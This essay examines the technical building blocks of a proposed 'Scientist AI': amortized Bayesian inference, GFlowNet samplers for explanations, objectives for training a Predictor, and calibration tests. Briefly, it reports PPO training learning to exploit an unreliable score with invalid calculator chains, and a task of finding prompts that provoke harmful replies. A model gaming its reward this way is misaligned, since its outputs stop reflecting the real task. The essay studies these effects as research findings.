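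Dax and colleagues can also correct the network's errors. They calculate how probable the measured signal would be under each proposed set of 17 values, then use this to reweight the proposals so that values the network suggests too often count for less. For a merger observed in 2017, the efficiency was 10.8%, which means that 100,000 weighted proposals were worth about 10,800 draws from the exact posterior. A very low efficiency would be a sign that the network had approximated the posterior badly.

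This correction relies on the same physical model as the simulator, so it can't fix mistakes in that model. The simulations assume that the statistical properties of detector noise stay constant, but the 2017 signal overlapped with a loud burst of interference. When the network analysed only the data from before that merger, the true position in the sky lay at the edge of its predicted region. Dax and colleagues suggest the interference may have caused this.

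### Overconfidence, and one network for every question

Without such a correction, the network's approximation errors remain, and they often make its posteriors overconfident. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested the main algorithms then in use and found that all of them could produce posteriors that were too narrow, excluding values that the data allow. If a method's 95% ranges contained the truth only 80% of the time, a scientist who relied on them would reject the true value in one case in five instead of one in twenty.

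*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) reviews this work and argues that a posterior that is too wide does much less harm than one that is too narrow. Scientists use posteriors mainly to rule out false hypotheses, and a posterior that is too wide rules out fewer of them. Since perfect approximations are not achievable, developers should at least try to avoid overconfidence.

One remedy is to train several networks separately and combine their outputs, which made the posteriors more reliable in experiments by Hermans and colleagues. Another is Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation, a training method that tends to produce wider posteriors. Gilles Louppe, one of Hermans's co-authors, presented it in a talk summarized in *AI for Science* (2023).

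Such caution suits a guardrail better than a research tool, because wide, overlapping estimates don't help a scientist decide which compounds to test. These remedies also don't protect against a wrong simulator. In the faulty-recorder example, the network's posterior would have to be almost three times as wide, but nothing in the simulated data would show this.

Another source of error is that a single network has to answer every question. Training minimizes the average penalty, which rare questions hardly affect. Suppose one kind of question makes up a millionth of the training examples, and the network answers it so badly that the penalty on each of those examples is 5 higher. The average rises by only 0.000005. Developers watching the average would never notice, even if the rare questions were about dangerous pathogens.

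Dax and colleagues found that a network covering every plausible pair of neutron stars is less well suited to any particular pair. A typical signal narrows one combination of the two masses to about a thousandth of its initial range, so most of that range is irrelevant to any one event. They therefore trained their network on many narrow ranges and gave it the applicable range as an input each time. For a new signal, a quick scan first finds the right range.

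The Explainer would serve a similar purpose in a Scientist AI, since it uses extra computation on the question at hand. But the scan works because neutron stars differ in known ways that a few numbers can describe, and we have no such list of the ways that questions about the world differ.

### No simulator for the world

Simulated training examples come with the right answers because the data is generated from those answers. Nobody can produce answers this way for a statement such as "compound C lowers blood pressure". The developers of a Scientist AI have only one dataset, from the real world, and most of what users want to know is latent.

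The Predictor therefore has a different training task from TabPFN, which receives a whole dataset as input and learns to handle any dataset it might get. The Predictor learns to answer many different questions about one dataset, which stays fixed throughout training. Its developers have no datasets from other real worlds to train it on.

Researchers might try to create a training set from the prior by generating random theories, much as TabPFN's designers generate random causal graphs. Since each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a program could in effect write theories by choosing each bit at random. But it would produce a particular 1,000-bit theory only about once in 10^301 attempts, and most of the other theories it produced would describe worlds nothing like ours. Random causal graphs are useful because many real data tables are simple enough to resemble the ones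 they generate.

*GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to train a network when nobody can sample from the posterior. One can often still score a given theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. GFlowNets learn from these scores to generate good theories more often than bad ones, so they don't need a simulator that supplies the correct answers. But the score is hard to compute for a theory of the whole world.

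The list of possible theories also has to include a correct one. Bengio and colleagues make this a formal requirement, which they argue is mild because the form they allow for theories is broad enough to express every known scientific model. The faulty recorder would be on the list too. But in practice, a theory that neither network has learned to take into account is effectively missing. If the Explainer never generates the theory that ten newspapers copied the same press release, the slower mode of reasoning can't correct for the copying.

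The 2026 paper makes a related assumption that every future event follows some mechanism that was already at work in the past. This is plausible for the laws of physics but less clear for new technologies or institutions, unless the system can work out their behaviour from more basic mechanisms it has already learned.

### What language models learn from the same penalty

Ordinary language models already train with this penalty on a huge scale. A model receives the beginning of a text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. The training examples come from human authors instead of a simulator. So the penalty clearly works on language. But minimizing it trains a model to estimate how likely people are to write something, while a Scientist AI has to estimate how likely it is that what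 they write is true.

A model might still learn to update like a Bayesian, since that would help it predict text. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) ran an easy test of this by giving language models sequences of tosses from biased coins. The models often started with a poor prior, such as a preference for heads, but then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The evidence also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias.

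*BayesBench* (2026) reported less reassuring results for models that saw up to 100 coin tosses, one per turn of a conversation, and had to predict the next one. The correct answers came from the same formula that gives 8/12 after seven heads in ten tosses. All the models tended to adjust their predictions in the right direction, but smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% when the correct answer was far from both. A poor prior could explain this overconfidence after a few tosses, but its influence should fade as the tosses accumulate. If the overconfidence persists, the updating itself must be at fault, and larger models don't automatically update correctly.

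Another test works even when nobody can calculate the correct answer. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. After seven heads in ten tosses, the forecast for heads is 2/3. Another head would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, these two forecasts average 2/3, the same as the current forecast. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models for this property, and researchers could test a Predictor the same way.

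Other researchers have tried to teach Bayesian updating directly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Linlu Qiu and others had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. From these choices it has to infer how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

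One version of the model trained on the users' true choices, and another trained on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. On new users, the version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. Before either kind of training, the model did little better than chance (33%).

The version with the Bayesian teacher also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. The other version gave them 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions. When they transferred these estimates from the Bayesian-trained version to the other one, its recommendations improved but remained worse than those of the Bayesian-trained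 version.

The true answers probably worked less well because they are noisy and training was limited. Any single choice by a user depends partly on preferences that the model couldn't have known yet. The Bayesian program's answers don't have this noise. In theory, the true answers should work almost as well given enough examples, because a user's choice is like the eleventh toss of the coin, and the best forecast of it is the Bayesian one.

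The experiment shows that a language model with 9 billion parameters can learn to update more like a Bayesian, and that this changes its internal estimates as well as its answers. But the teacher could calculate exact posteriors only because there were at most 625 possible sets of preferences, and no such teacher exists for the whole world, which a Scientist AI is meant to model.

### An objective that needs no teacher

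To train the Predictor without a teacher, developers need a different objective. Bengio and colleagues call this objective $J$ and leave its exact form open, but they require it to give each possible Predictor a score. The score must be zero if all of the Predictor's answers equal the posterior, and positive otherwise.

Nobody can calculate the posterior, so $J$ has to check the answers against the dataset, the prior and the rules of probability instead. Suppose the Predictor gives 70% to "C relaxes blood vessels" and, assuming that is true, 50% to "C lowers blood pressure". It must then give 35% to both being true. If the Predictor gives 50% instead, $J$ can penalize the inconsistency without anyone knowing what C does.

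$J$ must also favour explanations that make the recorded data probable and penalise explanations for their length, because consistency alone isn't enough. The prior, which takes no data into account, is perfectly consistent, and an elaborate conspiracy theory can be too. The hard part is combining these requirements so that the posterior is the only minimum, while keeping the computation feasible for billions of records.

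A single minimum also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with more training, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. They then prove in a few lines that unjustified confidence becomes rare, which follows almost directly from this assumption. For example, the share of questions where the Predictor gives a probability above 95% but the posterior is below 90% shrinks towards zero.

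They don't say how fast this happens. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and they leave it to future work to measure the error that remains with a given computing budget. Until then, they recommend safety margins. If the Predictor were always within 3 percentage points of the posterior, an estimate of 6% would guarantee that the posterior is below 10%. But to choose the margin, developers have to know how large the error is, and they can't calculate the posterior to measure it against. Müller and colleagues could measure their network's error because they picked problems with exact answers, and Dax and colleagues could measure theirs because they could calculate the probability of each signal.

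In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that a system trained towards a single optimum should become safer and more accurate with more computing power. The experiments with Gaussian processes support this where a simulator exists. That evidence is still missing for language, because the 2026 paper doesn't test a candidate objective on text.

Researchers could start with small fictional worlds. A program would generate, say, 20 yes-or-no facts with known causal links, along with characters who observe some of these facts and report them, honestly or not. The Predictor would train only on the reports and a few direct measurements. Twenty facts have about a million possible combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to calculate the exact posterior and compare it with the Predictor's answers.

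To pass, the Predictor would have to get closer to the exact posterior with each increase in computing power, steadily enough that researchers could predict the next larger version's error. Confident mistakes would also have to become rarer at a predictable rate, including on questions that seldom came up in training. Some of the worlds should contain surprises like the faulty recorder, such as characters who secretly copy each other's reports. An objective that worked only when the Explainer had already encountered the right kind of explanation would fail in those worlds.

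Such experiments would need little compute. Hollmann and colleagues trained TabPFN in two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, so a university group could test many candidate objectives in a year. Finding one that works is a research problem. Scaling it up would then be mostly engineering, but success with 20 facts would not show how it behaves with millions of statements, where it can only be checked indirectly.

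## Sampling competing explanations with GFlowNets

In a fictional world with 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer can work through every possible explanation of the data. For real questions it can examine only a handful, and the Explainer has to propose them. One candidate for this job is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and three co-authors introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and developers train it so that the probability of building each object is proportional to a given score. This works well when the score is fixed and easy to calculate. Training the Explainer would be harder because its score would come from a Predictor that is still learning.

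### Why the best explanation isn't enough

In the invented trial of compound C, the average blood pressure of 60 patients fell from 152 to 141. Suppose there are only three possible explanations: the patients ate less salt, they joined the trial when their blood pressure was unusually high by chance and would have fallen anyway, or C works. Each explanation's score is its prior times its likelihood. Suppose the scores are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 5. Dividing each number in the ratio by their sum, 8, gives posterior probabilities of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%.

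A scientist who sees only the best explanation won't know that there is a 37.5% chance that C had nothing to do with the fall. Yet reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that companies use to train reasoning models, tends towards a single answer because it favours whatever gets the highest average reward. If the reward is the explanation's score, a model that always answers "C works" gets 5 each time, while one that gives the three explanations in proportion to their scores gets an average of only 3.75.

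Another reason to keep several candidates is that the score is often only a rough guide to what a scientist wants. Jain and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where researchers often score a molecule by an estimate of how strongly it binds to a target protein. The estimate has errors, and a molecule that binds strongly may still be toxic because it also binds to other proteins. If every candidate is a variant of the top scorer, they may all fail for the same reason. Researchers can't test every molecule instead, since an estimated 10^60 small molecules are feasible.

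### How a GFlowNet divides probability

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time. Each partly built object is a state. The forward policy, $P_F$, gives the probability of each possible next step. The backward policy, $P_B$, gives the probability of each state that could have come just before a given state.

Probability in a GFlowNet is like water flowing through a network of pipes. The amount entering at the start is $Z$, the sum of all the scores. The water divides at each junction, and the forward policy gives the share that goes down each pipe. The amount that reaches each finished object should equal that object's score.

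For the trial of C, the first step decides whether C caused the fall. If something else did, a second step chooses between salt and the timing of the trial. Of the 8 units of flow that enter, 3 must go to the "something else" branch (1 for salt and 2 for timing) and 5 to the "C works" branch, so the first step has probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8. The second step has probabilities of 1/3 for salt and 2/3 for timing. Multiplying along each path gives 3/8 × 1/3 = 12.5% for salt, 3/8 × 2/3 = 25% for timing and 62.5% for C, as required.

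The trajectory balance condition states this for any path from the empty state $s_0$ to a finished object $x$ with score $R(x)$:

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

Only one path leads to each explanation here, so all the backward probabilities are 1. The condition holds for salt (8 × 3/8 × 1/3 = 1), for timing (8 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2) and for C (8 × 5/8 = 5).

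The backward policy matters when several paths lead to the same object. The network can draw the arrows of a ten-arrow diagram in about 3.6 million different orders, and each order is a separate path. If every path carried the full score, the network would produce such diagrams far too often. The backward probabilities divide the score among the paths. For example, if two paths lead to an object with a score of 2 and each has a backward probability of 1/2, each path carries a flow of 1.

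If the condition holds on every path, the network samples in proportion to the scores. This follows from summing both sides over all the paths that lead to $x$. The forward products sum to the probability of producing $x$, and the backward products sum to 1, so $Z \times P(x) = R(x)$ and $P(x) = R(x)/Z$.

During training, the penalty for a path is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Suppose an untrained network chooses between branches with a coin flip, and its estimate of $Z$ happens to be 8 already:

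| Explanation | Score | Flow the network sends | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less salt | 1 | 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 | 0.48 |
| Timing of the trial | 2 | 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 | 0 |
| C works | 5 | 8 × 1/2 = 4 | 0.05 |

The salt explanation gets twice the flow it should, so training lowers its probability and raises that of "C works". Training adjusts the estimate of $Z$ at the same time, so there is no need to add up all the scores, the step that makes Bayes' rule infeasible for large problems.

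The penalty can be zero on all paths at once, so the network can learn from any path, including one that a person or another program suggested. Ordinary reinforcement learning depends much more on the model's own latest attempts.

### Sampling causal graphs

Scientists often want to know which quantities influence which others, and they can draw the answer as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a GFlowNet to sample such graphs from the posterior distribution over graphs. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows and adds one at a time until it samples a stop action, and a filter excludes any arrow that would create a loop. A graph's score is its prior probability times the probability of the data given the graph. The second probability has an exact formula for the simple statistical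 models in these experiments.

With five variables there are 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues calculated it for 20 randomly generated problems with 100 data points each. The GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and for indirect paths from one variable to another correlated strongly with the exact ones.

With 20 variables there are about 10^72 graphs, so nobody can calculate the posterior by listing them all. Deleu and colleagues instead compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data. Across 25 datasets, the GFlowNet was competitive with the other leading methods. With 50 variables, and about 10^425 graphs, it was still competitive, but its results varied more. Deleu and colleagues say this was partly because the network had not learned to satisfy the balance condition closely.

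They also used 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, some taken after researchers had disturbed particular proteins. They measured how often each method gave a higher probability to an arrow in an accepted reference graph than to an arrow absent from it. Guessing would score 50%. The GFlowNet scored 70.0% and a standard rival sampler 66.5%. An earlier study had calculated the exact probability of each arrow, and those probabilities scored 81.6%. The GFlowNet's advantage over guessing was therefore more than a third smaller than that of the exact probabilities. The reference graph may be incomplete, which makes all three scores less certain.

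Deleu and colleagues found that the GFlowNet became harder to train as the amount of data grew, which is worrying for a Scientist AI because it would learn from an enormous dataset. With more data, the posterior concentrates on fewer graphs, and adding a single arrow can multiply or divide the score by a huge factor. Softening the scores would shrink these differences but change the answer. In the blood-pressure example, taking square roots would turn the scores of 1, 2 and 5 into 1, 1.41 and 2.24, and the probability that C works would drop from 62.5% to 48%. Deleu and colleagues suggest starting with softened scores and gradually restoring the original ones.

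These results are four years old, and later work has extended them. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), by Deleu and others, uses a single GFlowNet to infer both the arrows and the numbers that describe how each variable depends on its causes. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis that builds on this work, calls GFlowNets an ideal fit for the problem because a graph divides naturally into arrows. Explanations in ordinary language don't have such obvious parts.

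### Sampling chains of reasoning

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) applied the method to text by treating an explanation as the missing middle of a passage. Given the opening "The cat was hungry" and the ending "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", the network should supply something like "She ate a mouse". A language model can easily calculate how probable the complete text is, but it generates text from left to right, so it can't directly sample a middle that fits the ending. Hu and colleagues used the probability of the complete text as the score and trained a copy of the model to sample middles in proportion to it.

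They showed the difference from reinforcement learning by asking GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, for random whole numbers up to 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Reinforcement learning taught it to avoid invalid answers but left the preference in place, because every valid number received the same reward. After GFlowNet training, the numbers were almost uniformly distributed, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

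In a harder task, the model had to plan a chain of steps to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepts only two at a time. It trained on 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers but no steps. Each training problem contained three or four numbers. In the table, PPO is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and supervised fine-tuning means training the model to imitate worked solutions.

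| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO did badly partly because the score was unreliable. GPT-J gave high scores to some chains that didn't use the calculator correctly, and PPO learned to produce them. The GFlowNet did far better. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the way it covers the whole distribution instead of settling on one peak. This only partly protects it from a bad score, because it still produces bad chains in proportion to their scores. If a nonsensical chain has a score of 5 and two sound ones have scores of 1 and 2, 62.5% of the samples will be nonsensical.

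The GFlowNet's advantage also depended on the amount of labelled data. On a task of sorting statements from film reviews into facts and opinions, it scored 71.4% with ten labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, it scored slightly lower than supervised fine-tuning, at 87.7% compared with 89.7%.

GPT-J dates from 2021, and current models handle such arithmetic easily, so these figures are useful only for comparing training methods. Hu and colleagues note that their method improves how a model uses its knowledge but not the knowledge itself. If the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, the posterior that the GFlowNet samples from will be too. The score also reflects what people tend to write rather than what is true.

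### Longer chains and larger models

In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) used trajectory balance to speed up the kind of training that turns language models into reasoning models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pauses before each update while the model generates new answers. Bartoldson and colleagues instead let some processors generate answers continuously while another trained the model on a growing store of them, including answers from slightly older versions of the model. With 16 processors, 15 would generate answers and one would train the model.

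This made training at least four times faster, with results that matched or beat those of standard methods. The tasks were school mathematics, summarizing posts and finding prompts that provoke harmful replies. The mathematics model had only 1 billion parameters. The shared store may be the most useful part for a Scientist AI because it could hold explanations from many sources.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) worked at a larger scale, training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on chains of up to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On six mathematics benchmarks, the larger model averaged 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, another popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Another language model rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as those from PPO, the most diverse of the rivals. But on one set of competition problems, the smaller model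 scored 54.5%, while a simpler reinforcement learning method reached 66.7%.

All these scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but they show that the method can work on models five times the size of Hu and colleagues' and on much longer chains. Long chains did make training unstable at first. A chain's log-probability is a sum with one term per token, and with thousands of terms the updates became too large. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to change the balance condition, dividing the chain's log-probability under both the new model and the original one by the chain's length.

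This changes what the model samples. If $L$ is the length of a chain $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, $\hat r$ the reward and $\beta$ its weight, the modified penalty is zero when

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(L\,(\beta \hat r(y) - \log Z)\big)$$

The length now multiplies the effect of the reward. If two chains earn the same above-average reward and training doubles the probability of the one with 100 tokens, it would quadruple the probability of the one with 200. That may be harmless when the aim is to solve more problems, but it would make a Scientist AI favour explanations for being long, when its prior is supposed to favour short ones.

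### How to tell when sampling has failed

In a correctly trained GFlowNet, dividing any object's score by the probability of producing it gives $Z$. In the blood-pressure example, 1/0.125, 2/0.25 and 5/0.625 are all 8. Developers can check this ratio across samples. If it varies widely, the network isn't sampling in proportion to the scores.

A network can pass this check and still miss the best explanation. If it never samples the branch on which C works, it can settle on a $Z$ of 3, give salt 33% and timing 67%, and have a penalty of zero on everything it produces. The error appears only when someone supplies the missing explanation and finds that it has a high score but almost no chance of being sampled. Developers can search for such cases by training several networks from different starting points and testing each on the others' best explanations, but this helps only if at least one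 network has found what the others missed.

The remedy is to train the network on explanations it wouldn't currently generate. Deleu and colleagues sometimes added arrows at random, and Hu and colleagues reused stored chains. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that training only on the highest-scoring answers can reduce diversity, so they alternate between training on recent answers and on answers selected by reward.

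Training on old answers affects where a network's errors end up, because a real network never satisfies the balance condition exactly. If it did, the solution would be the same whatever the source of the training paths, as long as every path had some chance of appearing. Zhu and colleagues corrected for the use of old answers by weighting each one according to how likely the current model was to produce it. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

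It is also hard to tell which step in a long chain was at fault. Trajectory balance compares the probability of a complete chain with its final score, so a large penalty doesn't show whether the mistake was in step 3 or step 3,000. Hu and colleagues used a variant that applies the condition between every pair of points along the chain, which helps to locate the error but requires a score for unfinished chains. Scoring them is easy when every intermediate state is a valid object, like a graph with fewer arrows, but harder for an argument, which may be worthless until it is complete.

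The larger spaces are too big to explore fully. A network that evaluated a billion graphs every second for a year would cover about 3 × 10^16 of the 10^72 possible graphs for 20 variables. It has to generalize from that tiny fraction, and its probabilities for the remaining graphs are only as good as that generalization.

### Other ways to sample explanations

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the traditional alternative. It starts with one explanation and repeatedly proposes a small change. In the simplest version, it always accepts a change that raises the score and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. If it runs long enough, it visits explanations in proportion to their scores. But it may take far too long to move between good explanations that have little in common. If two explanations each score 5, and every route between them passes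 through one that scores 0.000005, the sampler will accept a step from either of them to the low-scoring one only once in a million tries on average.

MCMC needs no training, and its errors shrink as it runs. It is usually the better choice for a single dataset with a score that is quick to compute, especially if small changes are enough to move between good explanations. In one of Deleu and colleagues' tests on protein data, a simple MCMC method found a higher-scoring group of graphs than the GFlowNet did. But MCMC has to start again for each new question, while a GFlowNet can reuse its training, an advantage that *Proof Flow* (2024) points out for formal mathematical proofs. A GFlowNet therefore makes more sense for a Scientist AI, which would answer a great many questions.

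Sequential Monte Carlo builds many explanations in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones. It needs no training, and it works best when one can tell from an unfinished explanation whether it is on the right track, as with a text that must avoid certain words. If the decisive step comes last, the method may drop the right explanation early and finish with many copies of a few wrong ones. Hu and colleagues mention a version for language models, but their arithmetic test compared GFlowNets only with prompting, supervised fine-tuning and PPO, so it doesn't show whether GFlowNets or sequential Monte Carlo is the better sampler.

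Variational methods choose a manageable family of distributions and search it for the one closest to the posterior. They are fast and work well when the unknowns are continuous and the posterior has a single peak, but they can do badly on graphs. When Deleu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from one such method, BCD Nets, on the protein data, they got only two different graphs. Another, DiBS, produced more varied graphs, but many had very low scores and 1.5% contained loops, which the problem doesn't allow.

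Variety is lost because variational methods usually minimize the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which hardly penalizes omissions. Leaving out an explanation with posterior probability $p$ and scaling up the rest gives a divergence of only $-\log(1-p)$. That is 0.13 for the salt explanation and 0.01 for an explanation with a probability of 1%. In a guardrail, the 1% explanation could be the only one under which an action is dangerous.

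GFlowNets don't automatically avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a network trains only on its own samples, trajectory balance changes it, on average, in the same direction as minimizing the reverse divergence would. The added protection against omissions has to come from samples the network wouldn't have produced itself. Reinforcement learning, like GFlowNet training, can also aim for a whole distribution instead of a single best answer. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original version, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the ideal result is then such a distribution. In practice, a model that learns from its own samples can still stop exploring before it reaches that distribution.

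Developers can also combine these methods, using a GFlowNet to quickly propose explanations from different regions and then a short MCMC run to refine each one. When the score is reliable, they can reweight the samples to correct the proportions, as Dax and colleagues did for neutron stars.

### Training the Explainer alongside the Predictor

In Deleu and colleagues' experiments, the probability of a graph is how often the GFlowNet produces it. In a Scientist AI, the probabilities come from the Predictor instead. The Explainer only proposes statements, sometimes with an order or a graph that connects them. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

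This makes the design less sensitive to a poor Explainer. In the first example of the slower mode, the Explainer's statement was that the patients didn't know who was getting the compound, and the Predictor's averaged answer was 65%. Suppose the statement had instead been that the researchers assigned patients to groups at random. If the Predictor gives this a probability of 60%, and puts the chance that C works at 75% if the statement is true and 50% if it is false, the answer is again 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%. A perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same answer whichever statement the Explainer chose. Real Predictors won't be perfectly consistent, so the choice still matters, but a large disagreement between the answers would be a sign that something is wrong.

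If the Explainer were a GFlowNet, training it would require a score for each set of statements. The natural choice is the Predictor's probability that the statements are true, multiplied by the probability it would give the observation if they were true. This score would keep changing as the Predictor learned, which makes training difficult. Deleu and colleagues didn't have this problem because they had an exact formula for their score, and Hu and colleagues took theirs from a language model that stayed fixed while the GFlowNet trained.

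The two networks could then reinforce each other's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor, early in training, gives the timing explanation a score of 0.01 instead of 2. An Explainer that samples in proportion to the scores will propose it fewer than 2 times in 1,000, instead of 250. But the Predictor learns about unobserved statements largely through the Explainer's proposals, so it has few chances to correct the score. Training could end with two networks that agree with each other but give too little weight to a good explanation, and the estimates of $Z$ would not reveal the problem.

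The rule that the Explainer must include every claim in the query offers partial protection. If the query contains the trial report's claim that C works, the Predictor has to take into account whether it does. But the rule doesn't help with the timing explanation, which the report never mentions. Explanations that nobody has suggested yet, which scientists would most like to have, are the most exposed.

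Hu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to joint training. On the film-review task, they first trained a GFlowNet to sample reasons for each label, then trained the language model on those reasons. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with ten labelled examples and from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50, but it fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20. The experiment used a single round of training, on a task where every training example had a correct label. A Scientist AI would need many more rounds, and nobody knows whether most of its latent statements are true.

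Developers could make joint training more stable by training the Explainer against a frozen copy of the Predictor and updating the copy only occasionally. Deleu and colleagues similarly used a delayed copy of their own network to calculate part of the penalty. Developers could also recalculate the scores of stored explanations as the Predictor improves, and reserve part of each training batch for explanations from other sources, such as published theories or ordinary language models. These measures make it less likely that a good explanation disappears, but they don't guarantee that the two networks will converge on the posterior.

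The small fictional worlds proposed for testing the Predictor would also work for testing the Explainer. Researchers could deliberately start with a Predictor that is badly wrong about one good explanation, train both networks, and see whether they recover. The networks would pass if runs from many different starting points reached the same, correct probabilities, and if the compute needed for recovery stayed manageable as the worlds grew. They would fail if the runs reached different answers, even if each answer was self-consistent. The tests would need few resources. Sampling in proportion to a fixed score is now largely an engineering problem, but reliable joint training probably needs a new research result.

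If GFlowNets turn out to be unsuitable, LawZero could still build an Explainer some other way, because Bengio and colleagues specify only a trained network that proposes relevant statements. A language model trained to list possible explanations might work, perhaps with sequential Monte Carlo to refine the list, but it might need more computing power per question than a GFlowNet and miss more unusual explanations. Any replacement would still depend on the Predictor to judge its proposals, so changing the sampler wouldn't remove the risk that the Explainer and the Predictor neglect the same explanation.

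## Testing whether the probabilities can be trusted

However well the Explainer searches, the user still has to decide whether to rely on the Predictor's probability. That probability can be wrong because it differs from the posterior, or because the posterior itself is far from the true rate. Suppose the makers of compounds like C have left their failed trials unpublished, and nothing in the dataset hints at this. The posterior probability that C works might be 90%, although only 60% of such compounds do. A Predictor that outputs 90% matches the posterior exactly but is wrong about the world. One that outputs 60% is closer to the truth, but only by luck, because nothing in its data supports that answer.

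Bengio and colleagues distinguish the posterior given $n$ records, $P_n$, from the true distribution, $P^*$. Their safety theorem is relative to $P_n$, and they leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to recognize a given hazard. Developers therefore need to compare the system's answers with real outcomes to see whether they agree with the world, and use simulated data and consistency checks to see whether they could come from the posterior.

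### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The first test is to ask about events whose outcomes will soon be known. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is $q$, the expected penalty is

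$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Nobody can avoid the second part. The first part disappears only if $p = q$, so forecasters can't gain by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe.

The log score, which prior-data fitted networks are trained to minimize, has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.6. If the forecaster gave it 0.1%, the penalty is 6.9. The Brier penalties for the same two mistakes are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.998.

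Both scores mix calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A reliability curve shows calibration alone. It groups forecasts by stated probability and plots that probability against how often the events in each group happened. For a calibrated forecaster, the curve follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a doctor who gives every patient the average risk of a heart attack is calibrated but can't tell which patients to treat.

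Averages are also a poor guide to small risks. Suppose a Predictor gives 1% to each of 1,000 queries about possible accidents, and 30 of the accidents happen. The calibration error is only two percentage points, but the accidents happened three times as often as the Predictor estimated. Answering 3% every time would have improved the Brier score by just over 1%, from 0.0295 to 0.0291, and the log score by about 9%, from 0.148 to 0.135.

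Wide groups can hide even larger errors. Calibration error is often calculated with ten groups of equal width, so all forecasts below 10% fall into one group. Suppose the Predictor gives 0.1% to 500 queries, of which 10 come true, and 5% to another 500, of which 15 come true. The average forecast is 2.55% and the observed frequency is 2.5%, so the calibration error is close to zero, even though events in the first set happened 20 times as often as predicted. Tests of risk estimates should therefore use narrow groups near zero and report ratios as well as differences.

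### AI forecasters in 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

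Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its point about the baseline's age is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute also warned that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

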